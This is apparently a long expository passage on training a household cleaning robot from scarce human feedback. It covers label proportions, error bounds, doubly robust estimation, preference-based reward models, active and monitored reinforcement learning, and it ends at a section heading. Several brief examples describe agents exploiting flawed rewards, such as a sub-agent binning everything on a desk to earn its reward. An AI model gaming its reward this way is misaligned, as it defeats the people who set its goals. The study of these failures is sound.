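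A robot can make far fewer mistakes if it chooses the order in which it handles objects. If people want everything within some unknown distance of a desk, the robot can start with the nearest object and work outwards, setting each one aside until it finds one that nobody wants. It can then discard the rest, having made only one mistake. In an unfavourable order, it could keep making mistakes on a fixed share of the objects. But when only one kind of object is worth keeping, Devale and colleagues' criteria imply that mistakes still grow roughly with the square root of the number of objects, even if the robot chooses the order.

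The cleaning robot also has to wait longer for feedback than an apple taster does, because an owner may take weeks to come back for a scarf. It could shorten the wait by asking about its test objects.

### Learning from counts and hints

Distant supervision is another way to get more from a small amount of human effort. People provide facts about many decisions together, or rough hints that are often right, instead of judging each decision. For example, "About 1 thing in 200 in this bin belongs to somebody" is a fact about many decisions, and "Anything with a name written on it belongs to somebody" is a hint. One such hint can label thousands of objects, but its mistakes tend to repeat. If people tell the robot that used napkins are rubbish, it will mislabel every napkin with a sketch on it, and seeing more napkins won't correct the error.

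Researchers call one version of this problem learning from label proportions. The learner sees every object in a group, called a bag, but finds out only what fraction of the bag has a given property. The same problem occurs in online advertising, where some systems report how many people bought a product after a campaign but not which people.

A common method is proportion matching. A model gives each object a probability of having an owner, adds up the probabilities in each bag, and adjusts them until the totals match the known counts. Suppose that weeks with 200 wrappers and 80 handwritten notes average 1.4 losses, and weeks with 240 wrappers and 40 notes average 0.84. If $w$ and $v$ are the chances that a wrapper and a note have owners, then

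$$200w + 80v = 1.4, \qquad 240w + 40v = 0.84.$$

The solution is $w = 0.001$ and $v = 0.015$, so a note is 15 times as likely as a wrapper to belong to somebody, although nobody labelled any of the notes. This works only because the mix of wrappers and notes changes from week to week. If every week had 200 wrappers and 80 notes, many pairs of values would fit equally well.

*Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) improved on this method. For each bag, the new version compares how far the count is from the average count with how far the model's prediction is from the average prediction. It ignores a bag if the mismatch is too large to be plausible, and it checks the overall average separately. This reduces the noise that large bags otherwise add.

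For bags of size $k$, their method needs roughly $k/\beta$ objects to bring the model's average squared error within $\beta$ of the best possible, provided the right model is among the candidates. That is about $1/\beta$ bags, whatever their size. They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the hardest case. In that case, an accurate count for a bag of 280 objects helps only about as much as a label for one object.

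Candidate models are hardest to tell apart by counts when they predict the same total number of belongings but differ on which objects those are. Counts work much better when the predicted totals clearly differ. A yearly total may therefore show quite quickly that a robot is careless, but only slowly that it is careless with notes in particular.

Rare belongings also require a stricter error target. In the worked example, a model that called everything rubbish would have an average squared error of only 0.005, so $\beta$ must be much smaller to be useful. At $\beta = 0.0005$, the guarantee would require around 2,000 weekly counts, or 38 years. The robot could learn faster than this, because counts of rare events vary less than the general analysis allows for. However, the analysis assumes accurate counts and randomly formed bags, whereas a weekly question misses half the losses and the objects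 from the week of the office party are not a random sample.

### How many clean checks a rare error needs

Even perfect checks of individual objects reveal little about very rare errors until there are a great many of them. If $n$ independent checks find no error and $\pi$ is the true error rate, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-\pi)^n$. The largest rate that still gives this record a 5 percent chance is the 95 percent upper bound:

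$$\pi_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The exact formula appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the approximation to surgeons for any $n$ above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out a rate above about 3 percent, but not a rate of 2 percent.

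The earlier threshold for throwing away a phone was an error rate of 0.0002. Supporting it would take about 15,000 checks without an error, or 29 years at ten checks a week. A robot with exactly that error rate would have only a 5 percent chance of passing them all, while a robot with a tenth of that rate would have a 74 percent chance. A single error would raise the number of checks needed to about 24,000.

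The checks have to cover the right objects. If people check 15,000 random discards and only 15 of them are phones, the upper bound on the error rate for phones is about 18 percent, even if the checks find no mistakes.

The weekly question looks efficient by comparison. Each week without a report covers 280 discards, which is equivalent to about 140 perfect checks if people notice half of their losses. So 107 weeks without a report, or about two years, would support an average rate of 0.0002 across all discards. But this result depends on the share of losses that people notice. If they notice only one missing drawing in 20, supporting the same rate for the same number of discarded drawings would take ten times as long.

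### Pooling checks across homes

A company with robots in 1,000 homes could collect 15,000 checks in under two weeks if each household did ten a week. Pooling checks across homes is probably the only practical way to confirm such low error rates. However, the formula assumes that the checks are independent and have the same error rate, and homes differ.

Suppose 99 out of 100 homes never lose anything. In the other, an artist sketches on scrap paper, and 1 in every 100 objects the robot discards is something the artist wanted to keep. The average across all the homes is 1 in 10,000, which is half the permitted rate. The company could truthfully report that its robots met the standard while the artist kept losing sketches.

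Many checks from one home provide less evidence than the same number from different homes, because one household's habits affect all of them. The checks are evidence about the software that made the decisions, so they become weaker evidence after an update that changes how the robot recognises objects. Households that don't respond may also have different habits from those that do.

Pooling checks from many homes should work best for objects that people treat alike everywhere. Checks from a thousand homes can show that a robot recognises phones in dim light and that almost nobody wants a used tissue back, but they can't show whether a particular family treasures a chipped cup.

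## Learning a reward from a small share of checked episodes

The simplest way to train a robot on ten checks a year is to learn from those ten evenings and ignore the other 240. If the robot needs 1,000 evenings with rewards to learn a good policy, this will take a century. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that some earlier systems learned only during episodes in which a human trainer gave feedback. They consider this infeasible for tasks such as Atari video games, which take thousands of hours of practice.

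The original 2016 proposal for semi-supervised reinforcement learning listed four ways to use the records from the other 240 evenings:

- **Train a reward model.** The robot fits a model to the checked evenings and uses it to estimate the reward on the others, with less weight on the estimates it is less sure of.
- **Choose which rewards to see.** The robot learns to pick out notable events, such as finding a phone, and asks for the reward there.
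- **Improve the value estimates.** The value of a situation is the total reward the robot can expect from then on. Many algorithms calculate it as the immediate reward plus the average value of whatever follows, and unchecked evenings show what usually follows. If owners collect 18 of 20 shelved phones, the robot can learn that rate without anyone scoring its work.
- **Improve the model of the environment.** A robot that plans ahead has to predict the effects of its actions. It can learn from any evening that cups slide off a sloping shelf.

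Better value estimates and a better model of the environment help the robot predict what will happen, but it still needs rewards to learn whether people object to the result. Old records can also help it find those rewards. *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration* (2024) studies a system that uses recordings without rewards to explore more efficiently once it begins to act and receive rewards.

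The 2016 proposal also suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits the work between levels. A top-level agent makes a few broad decisions, such as "clear the desk by the window", and learns from the rare human verdicts. Lower-level agents carry out each decision and receive frequent artificial rewards for doing so. The top level might make 20 decisions an evening while the lower levels make thousands of small arm movements, so the verdicts have far fewer decisions to cover. However, a lower-level agent could earn its artificial reward in an unintended way, for example by throwing everything on the desk into the bin.

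### From a detailed evaluation to visible dirt

A reward model can predict the detailed evaluation in steps rather than directly from camera images. The robot might first learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed evaluation well, and then that visible dirt predicts that answer well. Each signal is easier to get than the one it predicts, so a very small number of detailed evaluations can support a lot of training.

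Suppose that over 250 evenings the staff carry out ten detailed evaluations and answer the question on 100 evenings, both chosen at random, and that the camera measures dirt every evening. Based on dirt alone, the predicted score averages 7.0 out of 10. On the 100 evenings with an answer, predictions based on the answers are 0.4 lower on average than predictions based on dirt. On the ten evenings with a detailed evaluation, the real scores are 0.6 lower than the predictions based on the answers. The best estimate of the yearly average is then

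$$7.0 - 0.4 - 0.6 = 6.0.$$

The robot also has to learn when each proxy is valid. Visible dirt may be a good proxy on pale tiles but a poor one on a patterned carpet. This chain doesn't work at all for belongings, as the binned phone showed. A chain for belongings would run from a careful search by the owner, to their answer to "did you lose anything?", to the robot's estimate of whether a discarded object had an owner.

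### Correcting a prediction with rare checks

The subtraction in that example is an instance of a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few accurate checks. Suppose each episode has a probability $c$ of getting a check, and let $r$ be the reward it deserves. The plain estimate counts $r/c$ if somebody checks the episode and zero otherwise. On average this gives $c \times r/c = r$, so the estimate is unbiased. But its variance, which is its average squared distance from $r$, is

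$$\frac{r^2(1-c)}{c}.$$

If people check 1 percent of episodes, the variance is $99r^2$. Each checked episode gets a weight of 100 and the rest get zero, so the result depends heavily on which episodes people happen to check.

Now suppose a reward model predicts $m$ for the episode. The corrected estimate uses $m$ everywhere and adds a correction on the checked episodes:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} m + \dfrac{r-m}{c} & \text{if somebody checks the episode,}\\[2mm] m & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

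The correction averages $r - m$, so the estimate is right on average, however bad the model is. The estimate's variance is $(r-m)^2(1-c)/c$. If the prediction $m$ is off by a tenth of $r$ and people check 1 percent of episodes, the variance is $0.99r^2$, compared with $99r^2$ without the prediction. But if the model predicts three times the true reward, the variance is four times that of the plain estimate.

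The hundredfold improvement overstates the benefit of a learned model, because it is measured against the plain estimate, which nobody would use if they could average the checked scores instead. That average is the same as a corrected estimate in which the model predicts the average checked score for every evening, so a learned model has to predict better than this constant. Suppose an evening's score typically differs from the average by 1.5 points out of 10, and a learned model's prediction is typically off by 0.8. With ten checks in 250 evenings, the standard error of the yearly average is about 0.46 points for the constant and 0.25 for the model. The constant would need about 32 checks to reach the same precision, so the model reduces the number of checks by a factor of about three, which is worthwhile but much less than a factor of 100.

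The method depends on several conditions:

1. Chance has to decide which episodes get a check. If staff answer only when something is missing, the checks overstate the losses. The probability may vary between episodes, provided it is never zero and the designers divide by the right one each time.
2. The designers have to know the rate. Suppose they assume 4 percent, but the staff ignore half the requests at random. The correction then removes only half of the model's error.
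3. The answers have to be accurate. If people overlook half their losses, the estimate will be too optimistic however good the statistics are.
4. The model's prediction for an episode must not depend on that episode's own check. A model that has memorised the checked evenings will seem to need no correction.

Statisticians know this combination as doubly robust estimation. If the designers assume a rate of $c$ and the true rate is $c'$, the bias is

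$$\left(\frac{c'}{c} - 1\right)(r - m).$$

The bias is zero if either the assumed rate or the prediction is right. If both are wrong, the two errors multiply, so a rate that is wrong by half and a prediction that is off by a tenth leave a bias of 5 percent. Prediction-powered inference, a more recent method, uses the same kind of correction to calculate confidence intervals. With enough random checks, a poor model makes the interval wide but still reliable.

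### Belongings are harder to predict than cleanliness

A cleanliness score can easily be off by a tenth, but a belonging is either lost or not. Suppose the robot discards 10,000 objects a year, 50 of them belong to somebody, and each loss costs 20 dollars, for a true total of 1,000 dollars. If people check a random 1 percent of the discards, the plain estimate of that total has a standard error of about 1,400 dollars.

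Adding a good ownership model lowers the standard error only to about 1,000 dollars. The model correctly classifies 9,900 objects as rubbish and gives each of the other 100 a 50 percent chance of having an owner, and half of them do. It is perfectly calibrated, but its predicted loss of 10 dollars is off by 10 dollars for each of those 100 objects, because the real loss is either 0 or 20 dollars.

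Moving the checks helps much more. The same 100 or so checks could cover each doubtful object with a probability of 50 percent and each of the others with a probability of 0.5 percent. The standard error then falls to 100 dollars, and the estimate stays unbiased because the designers know both probabilities. (What a robot should pay for a check is a separate question.)

The estimate is weakest when the model wrongly dismisses an object. If one napkin with a sketch on it is among the 9,900, the standard error rises from 100 to about 300 dollars. The robot will probably never get a check on the napkin, but if it does, the napkin will count as 4,000 dollars of losses. The small chance of a check on apparent rubbish is still worth keeping, because without it the estimate would miss such losses completely.

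### How far a reward model can stretch human feedback

The corrected estimate measures how well a robot is doing. A robot could also train on corrected rewards, but a single large correction can make training unstable. Most experiments on this problem instead train on the predicted rewards without correcting them, so errors in the reward model remain until new labels change it.

Christiano and colleagues produced the best-known early results. Their system never saw the true reward. It showed people two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A reward model $\hat r$ assigned a number to each moment, and the model's probability that a person would prefer clip 1 was

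$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}},$$

where $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model expects people to prefer the first clip 73 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, which lowers this to 71 percent. Training adjusted the model to make the answers people actually gave more probable. Meanwhile, the agent practised for the highest predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplied new clips.

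On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of the seven games and matched or beat ordinary training on some, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so a task required between half an hour and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour with no existing reward, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

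To choose which clips people should compare, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the earlier answers and picked the clips on which the models disagreed most. In tests with simulated answers, this method did worse on some tasks than picking clips at random. The researchers describe disagreement as a crude approximation and suggest choosing questions by the expected value of the answer instead.

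The timing of the labels mattered a lot. In the same tests with simulated answers, a model that got all its feedback at the start learned only part of the true reward, because the agent later reached situations that the early clips didn't cover. In the table-tennis game Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies. An office should spread its ten checks over the year, because a reward model trained in January, when the robot was still binning everything, may not accurately score what the robot does in June.

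A more basic difficulty is that a two-second clip can show a whole backflip, but not whether discarding an object was a loss to anyone. A contractor who sees the robot throw away a napkin has to guess whether anyone wanted it, so thousands of such comparisons could teach the robot only what contractors think rubbish looks like.

### When the checks come from another place

A reward model can also fail because the robot faces a new setting. Finn and colleagues tested this with simulated robots that received rewards in some settings but had to practise without them in harder ones. In one task, a robot learned with rewards to jump a 0.2-metre wall, then practised without them on a 0.5-metre one. In another, the robot's arm became up to 100 times heavier.

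They compared four ways of training and measured success across a wide range of easy and hard settings:

| Task | Practice only where rewards are visible | Reward model fitted to the labels | Finn and colleagues' method | True reward in every setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering around an obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reaching with a heavier arm | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jumping a wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

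On two of these three tasks, the robot performed worse after extra practice with an ordinary reward model than with no extra practice. The model had learned only from the easy settings, and its errors in the hard settings misled the robot.

Finn and colleagues' method treats the robot's own successful runs in the easy settings as demonstrations. While the robot practises in a hard setting, the system adjusts the reward model so that the demonstrations score well compared with the current attempts, trains the robot on the adjusted model, and repeats the process. If the robot finds a bad behaviour that the model scores too highly, the next adjustment tends to lower that score, because the demonstrations contain nothing like it. On a fourth task, in which the arm had to find its target from an image, the method succeeded 92 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent when the robot practised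 only where rewards were visible.

The method even beat training on the true reward in two of the tasks in the table. Finn and colleagues explain that a true reward can be hard to learn from, and a learned reward may give a robot more guidance on the way to its goal.

These results are most relevant to a company that trains robots in a well-equipped laboratory and then sends them to offices. They are less relevant to an office with ten checks a year, because the robots could collect as much experience with rewards as they needed in the easy settings. Treating past successes as demonstrations could also teach a robot to discard things people want to keep. If nobody in the laboratory ever wanted scrap paper back, the successful runs will include throwing it away, and the robot will learn to do the same in an artist's studio.

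### Filling the gaps with the lowest reward

Another option is to fill in the missing rewards without a model. This matters most in offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from existing recordings without further practice. The usual approach is to fit a reward function to the labelled recordings and use it to label the rest, as in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a much cruder method, giving every unlabelled step a reward of zero on a scale where zero is the lowest reward in the task.

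Recording a reward of zero for unchecked steps works surprisingly well if the checked steps are a random sample. Suppose people check a share $c$ of the times the robot takes a certain action, and the action deserves a reward of $r$. Its average recorded reward is then $cr + (1-c)\times 0 = cr$. Every action's average shrinks by the same factor, so the best action still has the highest average. Dividing by $c$ would recover the plain estimate from earlier.

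Yu and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated hopping robot with 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones. The recordings came from robots with different skill levels. A score of about 100 corresponds to expert performance.

| Labelled recordings | Unlabelled recordings | Labelled only | Zero for the rest | Zero, with selection | True rewards for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
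| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |

The first row is close to the case of a robot that has a random 1 percent of its work checked. Ignoring the unlabelled steps gave 77.1, while giving them all a reward of zero gave 108.4, nearly as good as the result with every reward known. Filling in zeros beat using the labelled data alone in five of the seven combinations that Yu and colleagues tried.

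The third and fourth rows show the two failures, which seem to have different causes. With expert labelled data and mediocre unlabelled data, even the true rewards gave only 64.6, so the mediocre recordings were probably the main problem. With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, the true rewards gave 38.9 and zero labels gave 9.9, so the wrong labels caused that failure. Both results improved when the system kept only the unlabelled steps whose value, estimated cautiously, was high compared with the labelled steps.

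Giving unchecked episodes a reward of zero also often works better than using a learned reward model. On four simulated tasks with doors and drawers, robots succeeded 56 percent of the time with zero rewards and 41 percent with a reward model. The reward model's results varied widely, from 99 percent at closing a door to 0 percent at opening one. Yu and colleagues' explanation for the overall advantage is that a reward of zero is never too high, whereas a reward model overrates some actions and training then steers the robot towards them.

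A cleaning robot's designer could easily choose the wrong reward to record for unchecked cases. If the reward is the negative of people's losses, zero is the highest possible reward and means that nobody lost anything. Suppose the staff sometimes answer questions about their belongings, but nobody ever asks visitors. If the designer recorded zero for every unchecked case, binning a visitor's scarf would look perfectly safe. Recording the lowest reward instead would make binning the scarf and shelving it look equally bad, so the robot wouldn't learn to keep the scarf, but it would have no reason to prefer the bin.

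### Adding corrections to a proxy

The methods described so far learn from scores or comparisons. People can also say what the robot should have done instead, while an easily measured proxy reward, such as one based on visible dirt, guides the rest of its learning. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns from both corrections and a proxy reward. The system shows a person short stretches of its past behaviour, and the person may pick a moment and name a better action. In the experiments, people or simulated labellers corrected at most 1 percent of the steps.

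After each batch of corrections, the system adjusts its estimates until it usually rates the corrected action highest in the corrected situation. It then trains on the proxy reward while still fitting the corrections, so they also affect earlier and later steps. For situations without a correction, a recent copy of the system provides provisional labels, which keep the policy from changing too quickly.

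Most of the tests used simulated labellers, which were themselves trained game-playing programs. In these Atari games, the proxy recorded only whether the score went up or down, not by how much:

| Game | Proxy only | Corrections only (better of two methods) | Both, larger set of corrections | Both, smaller set | Simulated labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2.0 | 25.0 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 66.1 |
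| Frostbite | 2,766 | 3,410 | 4,818 | 3,368 | 5,648 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 17,863 | 26,866 |

The combination clearly beat either source alone in these games with the larger set of corrections, but with the smaller set it did worse on Hero than the proxy alone, so a few corrections aren't always better than none. The system remained reliable when up to a quarter of the corrections were random, and when half were random it still did better than the labeller that supplied them.

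Jiang and colleagues also ran a small test with real people, who supplied 500 corrections for a simulated car on a motorway. The proxy penalised only crashes. The car drove fast and overtook well, but it crashed in 22 percent of episodes. A car trained to imitate the corrections without the proxy crashed in 41 percent.

The combination relies on the two sources making mistakes on different items. Jiang and colleagues expect this to be common but have no theory of when it holds. It seems plausible for cleaning, where a dirt sensor correctly registers crumbs as litter but also registers phones, and a person reviewing the evening's photographs would correct that error. Both sources may fail on a napkin with a sketch on it, since the sensor registers it as litter and a reviewer who didn't draw the sketch may also take it for litter.

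Reviewing past behaviour also suits an office better than live supervision. In Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues' *Robot Learning on the Job* (2023), an operator watches the robot continuously and takes over when it is about to fail. In training, the system, Sirius, gives more weight to the operator's actions and less to the robot's actions just before a takeover. It improved success rates on real robots by 27 percent over the best earlier methods. But like Tan and colleagues' robot, it treats uncorrected work as reasonably good, so somebody has to be watching.

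### Robot reward models and ownership

Recent work aims to build reward models that many robots can share. *Scaling Human Supervision for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that the real world provides no automatic supervision and that human demonstrations and interventions are expensive. It therefore turns the human supervision into a reward model, which lets a robot keep improving with less human input.

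The Stanford AI Lab's blog describes two systems from 2021 that show how such models can learn from cheap labels. For the first, LOReL, online workers wrote one sentence about each video of a robot at a desk, saying, for example, what it had opened or picked up. A model that started from a pretrained language model then learned to judge whether the change between two images fulfilled a written instruction. A real robot trained this way had a 66 percent success rate across five tasks. LOReL handled some rewording of familiar instructions but did not generalise well to new tasks.

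The second system, DVD, learned from a small amount of robot data and many videos of people. It predicted whether two videos showed the same task, so a video of a person could serve as the instruction. Adding the human videos improved success by more than 20 percent, both in unfamiliar surroundings and on unfamiliar tasks. The human videos already existed, so this gain required little new labelling of robot data.

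Liang (2026), in *Data-efficient Robot Learning using Natural Human Guidance*, presents a more ambitious successor called Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that learns by comparing recordings of robots. Liang uses it to train robots without a person scoring each attempt, to detect failures in unfamiliar situations, and to select useful recordings for training. These uses all concern how well a robot carries out a task, and the experiments do not cover ownership.

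A model that judges task completion accurately could still give the cleaning robot the wrong reward. Given the instruction "clear the table" and images from before and after, it should give the highest reward whether the robot binned a used napkin or a child's drawing. A more precise instruction, such as "bin the rubbish and keep the belongings", helps only if the model can distinguish rubbish from belongings.

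A designer could instead keep the two judgements separate. Let $t$ be the value of getting an object out of the way, with $p$ and $L$ again standing for the probability of an owner and the owner's loss. The predicted reward for binning the object is then

$$m = t - pL.$$

If $t$ is 10 cents, binning a wrapper with a 2 percent chance of an owner and a loss of 5 cents has a predicted reward of 9.9 cents. For a phone with a 95 percent chance of an owner and a loss of 500 dollars, the predicted reward is about minus 475 dollars. Recordings from other robots can show whether an object is out of the way. For $p$ and $L$, the robot depends much more on the people in its own office, whose random checks can correct $m$ as described above.

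## Learning when every look at the reward has a price

Random checks can correct a reward model, but each check takes somebody's time. If the answer helps with only one small object, the shelf space it saves isn't worth that time. A check can be worth the time when its answer also applies to objects the robot will find later. Once somebody has said that the grey plastic lids in the kitchen are rubbish, the robot can use that answer for every such lid it finds from then on.

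In active reinforcement learning, as Krueger and colleagues define it, the learner chooses an action at every step and also decides whether to observe the reward for that action. Its score is the sum of all the rewards, observed or not, minus a fixed amount $c$ for each observation. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial in which the two treatments are cheap but doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each additional patient. If the treatments look almost equally good after 200 patients, the next evaluation may not be worth the money.

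### One question and the objects still to come

Suppose the robot finds a new kind of object, which is rubbish with probability 0.5. The robot gains 1 point for each correct discard, loses 9 for each wrong one, and gets 0 for setting an object aside. It loses 5 points if it asks a question, but one answer is enough to learn whether all objects of that kind are rubbish.

Without asking, the robot should use the shelf, because discarding has an expected value of $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 9 = -4$. If it asks, there is an even chance that the kind is rubbish, in which case it gains 1 point for each of the $n$ objects still to come, including the one in front of it. Asking is therefore worth

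$$0.5n - 5,$$

which is positive if $n$ is more than 10. For a single object the question loses 4.5 points, and for 250 objects it gains 120.

Waiting does not help if the robot already knows how many objects are coming. With 12 to come, asking now is worth 1 point, but asking after shelving two of them is worth nothing. Krueger and colleagues argue more generally that when rewards do not change over time, a learner that declines to look has the same information at the next step and less time to use it, so the best strategy is to look for a while and then stop for good.

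A robot rarely knows how common a new kind of object will be, though, and it can find out by waiting, which uses no human checks. Suppose half of all new kinds never appear again and the other half appear 40 times in all. Asking about the first object is worth 5.25 points on average, while shelving it and asking only if a second one appears is worth 7.25. Krueger and colleagues note that a learner can study how its surroundings behave without seeing rewards, and that it should sometimes do so before asking to see any.

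A robot that stops checking for good cannot notice when the answer changes. Suppose it learns that cardboard tubes are rubbish and expects 250 of them. After the first 100, an artist moves in and wants the rest. The robot keeps discarding them, so it gains 100 points and then loses 1,350, and it never sees a reward that would correct it.

A designer who expects changes can make the robot ask again. Suppose that a kind of rubbish becomes wanted about once in every 1,000 objects. If the robot asks after every $k$ objects, it discards about $k/2$ wanted ones before it notices a change. The average cost per object is roughly

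$$\frac{5}{k} + \frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{k}{2} \times 9,$$

which is lowest at a $k$ of about 33. The robot then spends or loses about 0.3 points per object, out of a possible gain of 1. Shelving an occasional tube as a test, as in apple tasting, would also reveal the change.

### Why ordinary exploration never asks

Most reinforcement learning systems explore by simple rules that work well when every action shows its reward. Krueger and colleagues and Schulze and Evans explain why these rules fail when looking costs something. The new kind of object shows how:

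- **Optimism.** An optimistic learner assumes the best about anything uncertain, tries it, and lowers its estimate if the reward disappoints. The optimistic robot assumes that the new kind is rubbish. It expects 1 point from discarding and minus 4 from discarding and asking, so it discards without asking. The true average is minus 4 per object, but it never sees a disappointing reward.
- **Thompson sampling.** The learner draws one possible world at random from its beliefs and acts as if that world were real. In half the draws the object is rubbish and in half it is not, but within each imagined world the answer is already known, so no question is worth buying.
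- **Random trials.** A robot that sometimes asks at random will learn that any action with a question attached scores 5 points less than the same action without one. It learns to stop asking, whether or not it has learned anything useful by then.

Calculating the value of one more answer is better, but it can also fail. Suppose people's answers are right only 80 percent of the time. After one answer of "rubbish", discarding is worth $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$, so the robot would use the shelf whatever it heard. A single answer is therefore worthless, and a robot that values answers one at a time would never ask, even if a million objects were coming. Two independent answers of "rubbish" raise the probability that the object is rubbish to about 94 percent, and discarding is then worth 0.41 points. If the robot asks a second time only when the first answer is "rubbish", asking is worthwhile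 once at least 54 objects are to come.

Close decisions also lose the learner more when each look at the reward carries a penalty. An ordinary learner loses little while comparing two almost equally good actions, because picking the slightly worse one hardly matters. A learner penalized for looking takes the full penalty each time, however small the difference between the actions. According to Krueger and colleagues, the worst-case shortfall over $n$ choices grows as $n^{2/3}$ instead of $n^{1/2}$. For 10,000 choices that is about 464 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

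### Planning when to ask

Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb called the mind-changing cost heuristic. The learner estimates $m$, the number of looks it would need to change its mind about which action is best. It also estimates how much it stands to lose if it commits to its current favourite for all the remaining steps. It pays for a look only if

$$c\,m < \alpha \times \text{expected loss from committing now},$$

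where $\alpha$ is a setting that makes it more or less willing to ask. In the example, one answer is enough and committing to the shelf forgoes an expected $0.5n$ points. With $\alpha = 1$ the rule becomes $5 < 0.5n$, which is the right answer. In simulations with prices of 2 and 50 per look, the heuristic never quite beat the best alternative at either price, but it coped better with both.

Some rewards are never worth observing because they cannot affect a decision. If the robot has to cross the lobby every evening whatever it does next, a score for crossing the lobby is useless. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small mazes. In Late Fork, all routes share the same first steps and then split, so the learner should observe rewards only at the split. In Early Fork, the choice comes first, so all the later rewards are relevant to it.

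Schulze and Evans also built a planner, BAMCP++, that estimates the value of asking by simulation. It treats the learner's beliefs as part of the learner's situation, so asking a question is an action that changes those beliefs. It simulates many possible futures, some with questions and some without, and picks the action with the best average result. BAMCP, the method it builds on, hardly ever asked questions. Its simulations relied on a simple learner that trained only on real answers and so could not use simulated ones. Simulated questions therefore seemed useless, BAMCP asked no real ones, and the simple learner never improved. BAMCP++ also trains the simple learner on simulated answers, and it runs several simulations before rejecting an action.

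The planner did well on small problems. The table compares its average scores with those of the mind-changing rule and an even simpler rule that looks at the reward the first $N$ times it tries each action. Each look carried a penalty of 0.5.

| Problem | BAMCP++ | Look the first $N$ times | Mind-changing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems with five situations each | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
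| Late Fork, shorter version, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Early Fork, longer version, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

The highest possible scores on the two mazes were 30 and 50. BAMCP++ did best in all four maze tests with 30 episodes, but the simplest rule did best in all four with 50, because there were more possible futures while the number of simulations stayed at 200,000. Even in a choice between two actions with 15 rounds left, the planner's estimates after 100,000 simulations still wrongly favored not asking.

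A rule such as "ask about the first three objects of each kind" might therefore work quite well in an office. Schulze and Evans warn that this rule suited their tests because all the rewards varied by about the same amount. With stray objects, the rewards vary more for some kinds than for others. One answer about used tissues is probably enough, but three answers about loose sheets of paper could easily miss the one sheet in 50 that somebody needs.

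### A separate model of the person who checks

Active reinforcement learning assumes that the robot gets an answer whenever it asks. In an office, the person may have gone home or may ignore the question. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to such cases. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, in which the current situation and action determine the reward and the probabilities of what happens next. The monitored version pairs the environment with a second such process, the monitor, which determines whether the learner sees its reward.

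| Part of the model | In the office |
|---|---|
| Environment state | Where the robot is and which objects lie around |
| Environment action | Bin an object, shelve it or move on |
| Environment reward, $r^e$ | How good or bad the result is for the people concerned |
| Monitor state | Who is in, and whether they are free to answer |
| Monitor action | Ask, or don't ask |
| Monitor reward, $r^m$ | The price of asking, as a negative number |
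| Observed reward, $\hat r^e$ | The answer, or the symbol $\bot$ if there is none |

Parisi and colleagues call the last item the "proxy reward". The learner should maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\left(r^e_t + r^m_t\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum contains the real reward $r^e$ even though the learner sees only $\hat r^e$.

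Suppose the robot bins a wanted scarf when nobody is there. Then $r^e = -9$, $r^m = 0$ and $\hat r^e = \bot$. If it had binned the scarf in front of the owner and asked her opinion, $r^e$ would still be $-9$, but $r^m$ would be $-5$ and the robot would have seen the $-9$. Because $\bot$ means the robot saw no reward, which differs from seeing a reward of zero, it should not conclude from the lack of feedback that the scarf was rubbish.

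The model also lets the robot plan to ask when it is likely to get an answer. For example, it can learn that Ana is usually at her desk until six and save the doubtful objects near her desk for half past five. In active reinforcement learning, the robot wouldn't need to plan this way because every query gets an answer.

Two of the usual assumptions fit an office badly. The first is that the monitor is truthful, meaning it shows either the real reward or nothing. If an owner hasn't noticed a loss, her "no" is a false reward rather than a missing one. The second is that the answer concerns what the robot has just done, so late reports don't fit without a much longer description of the situation.

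### Exploring without chasing rewards

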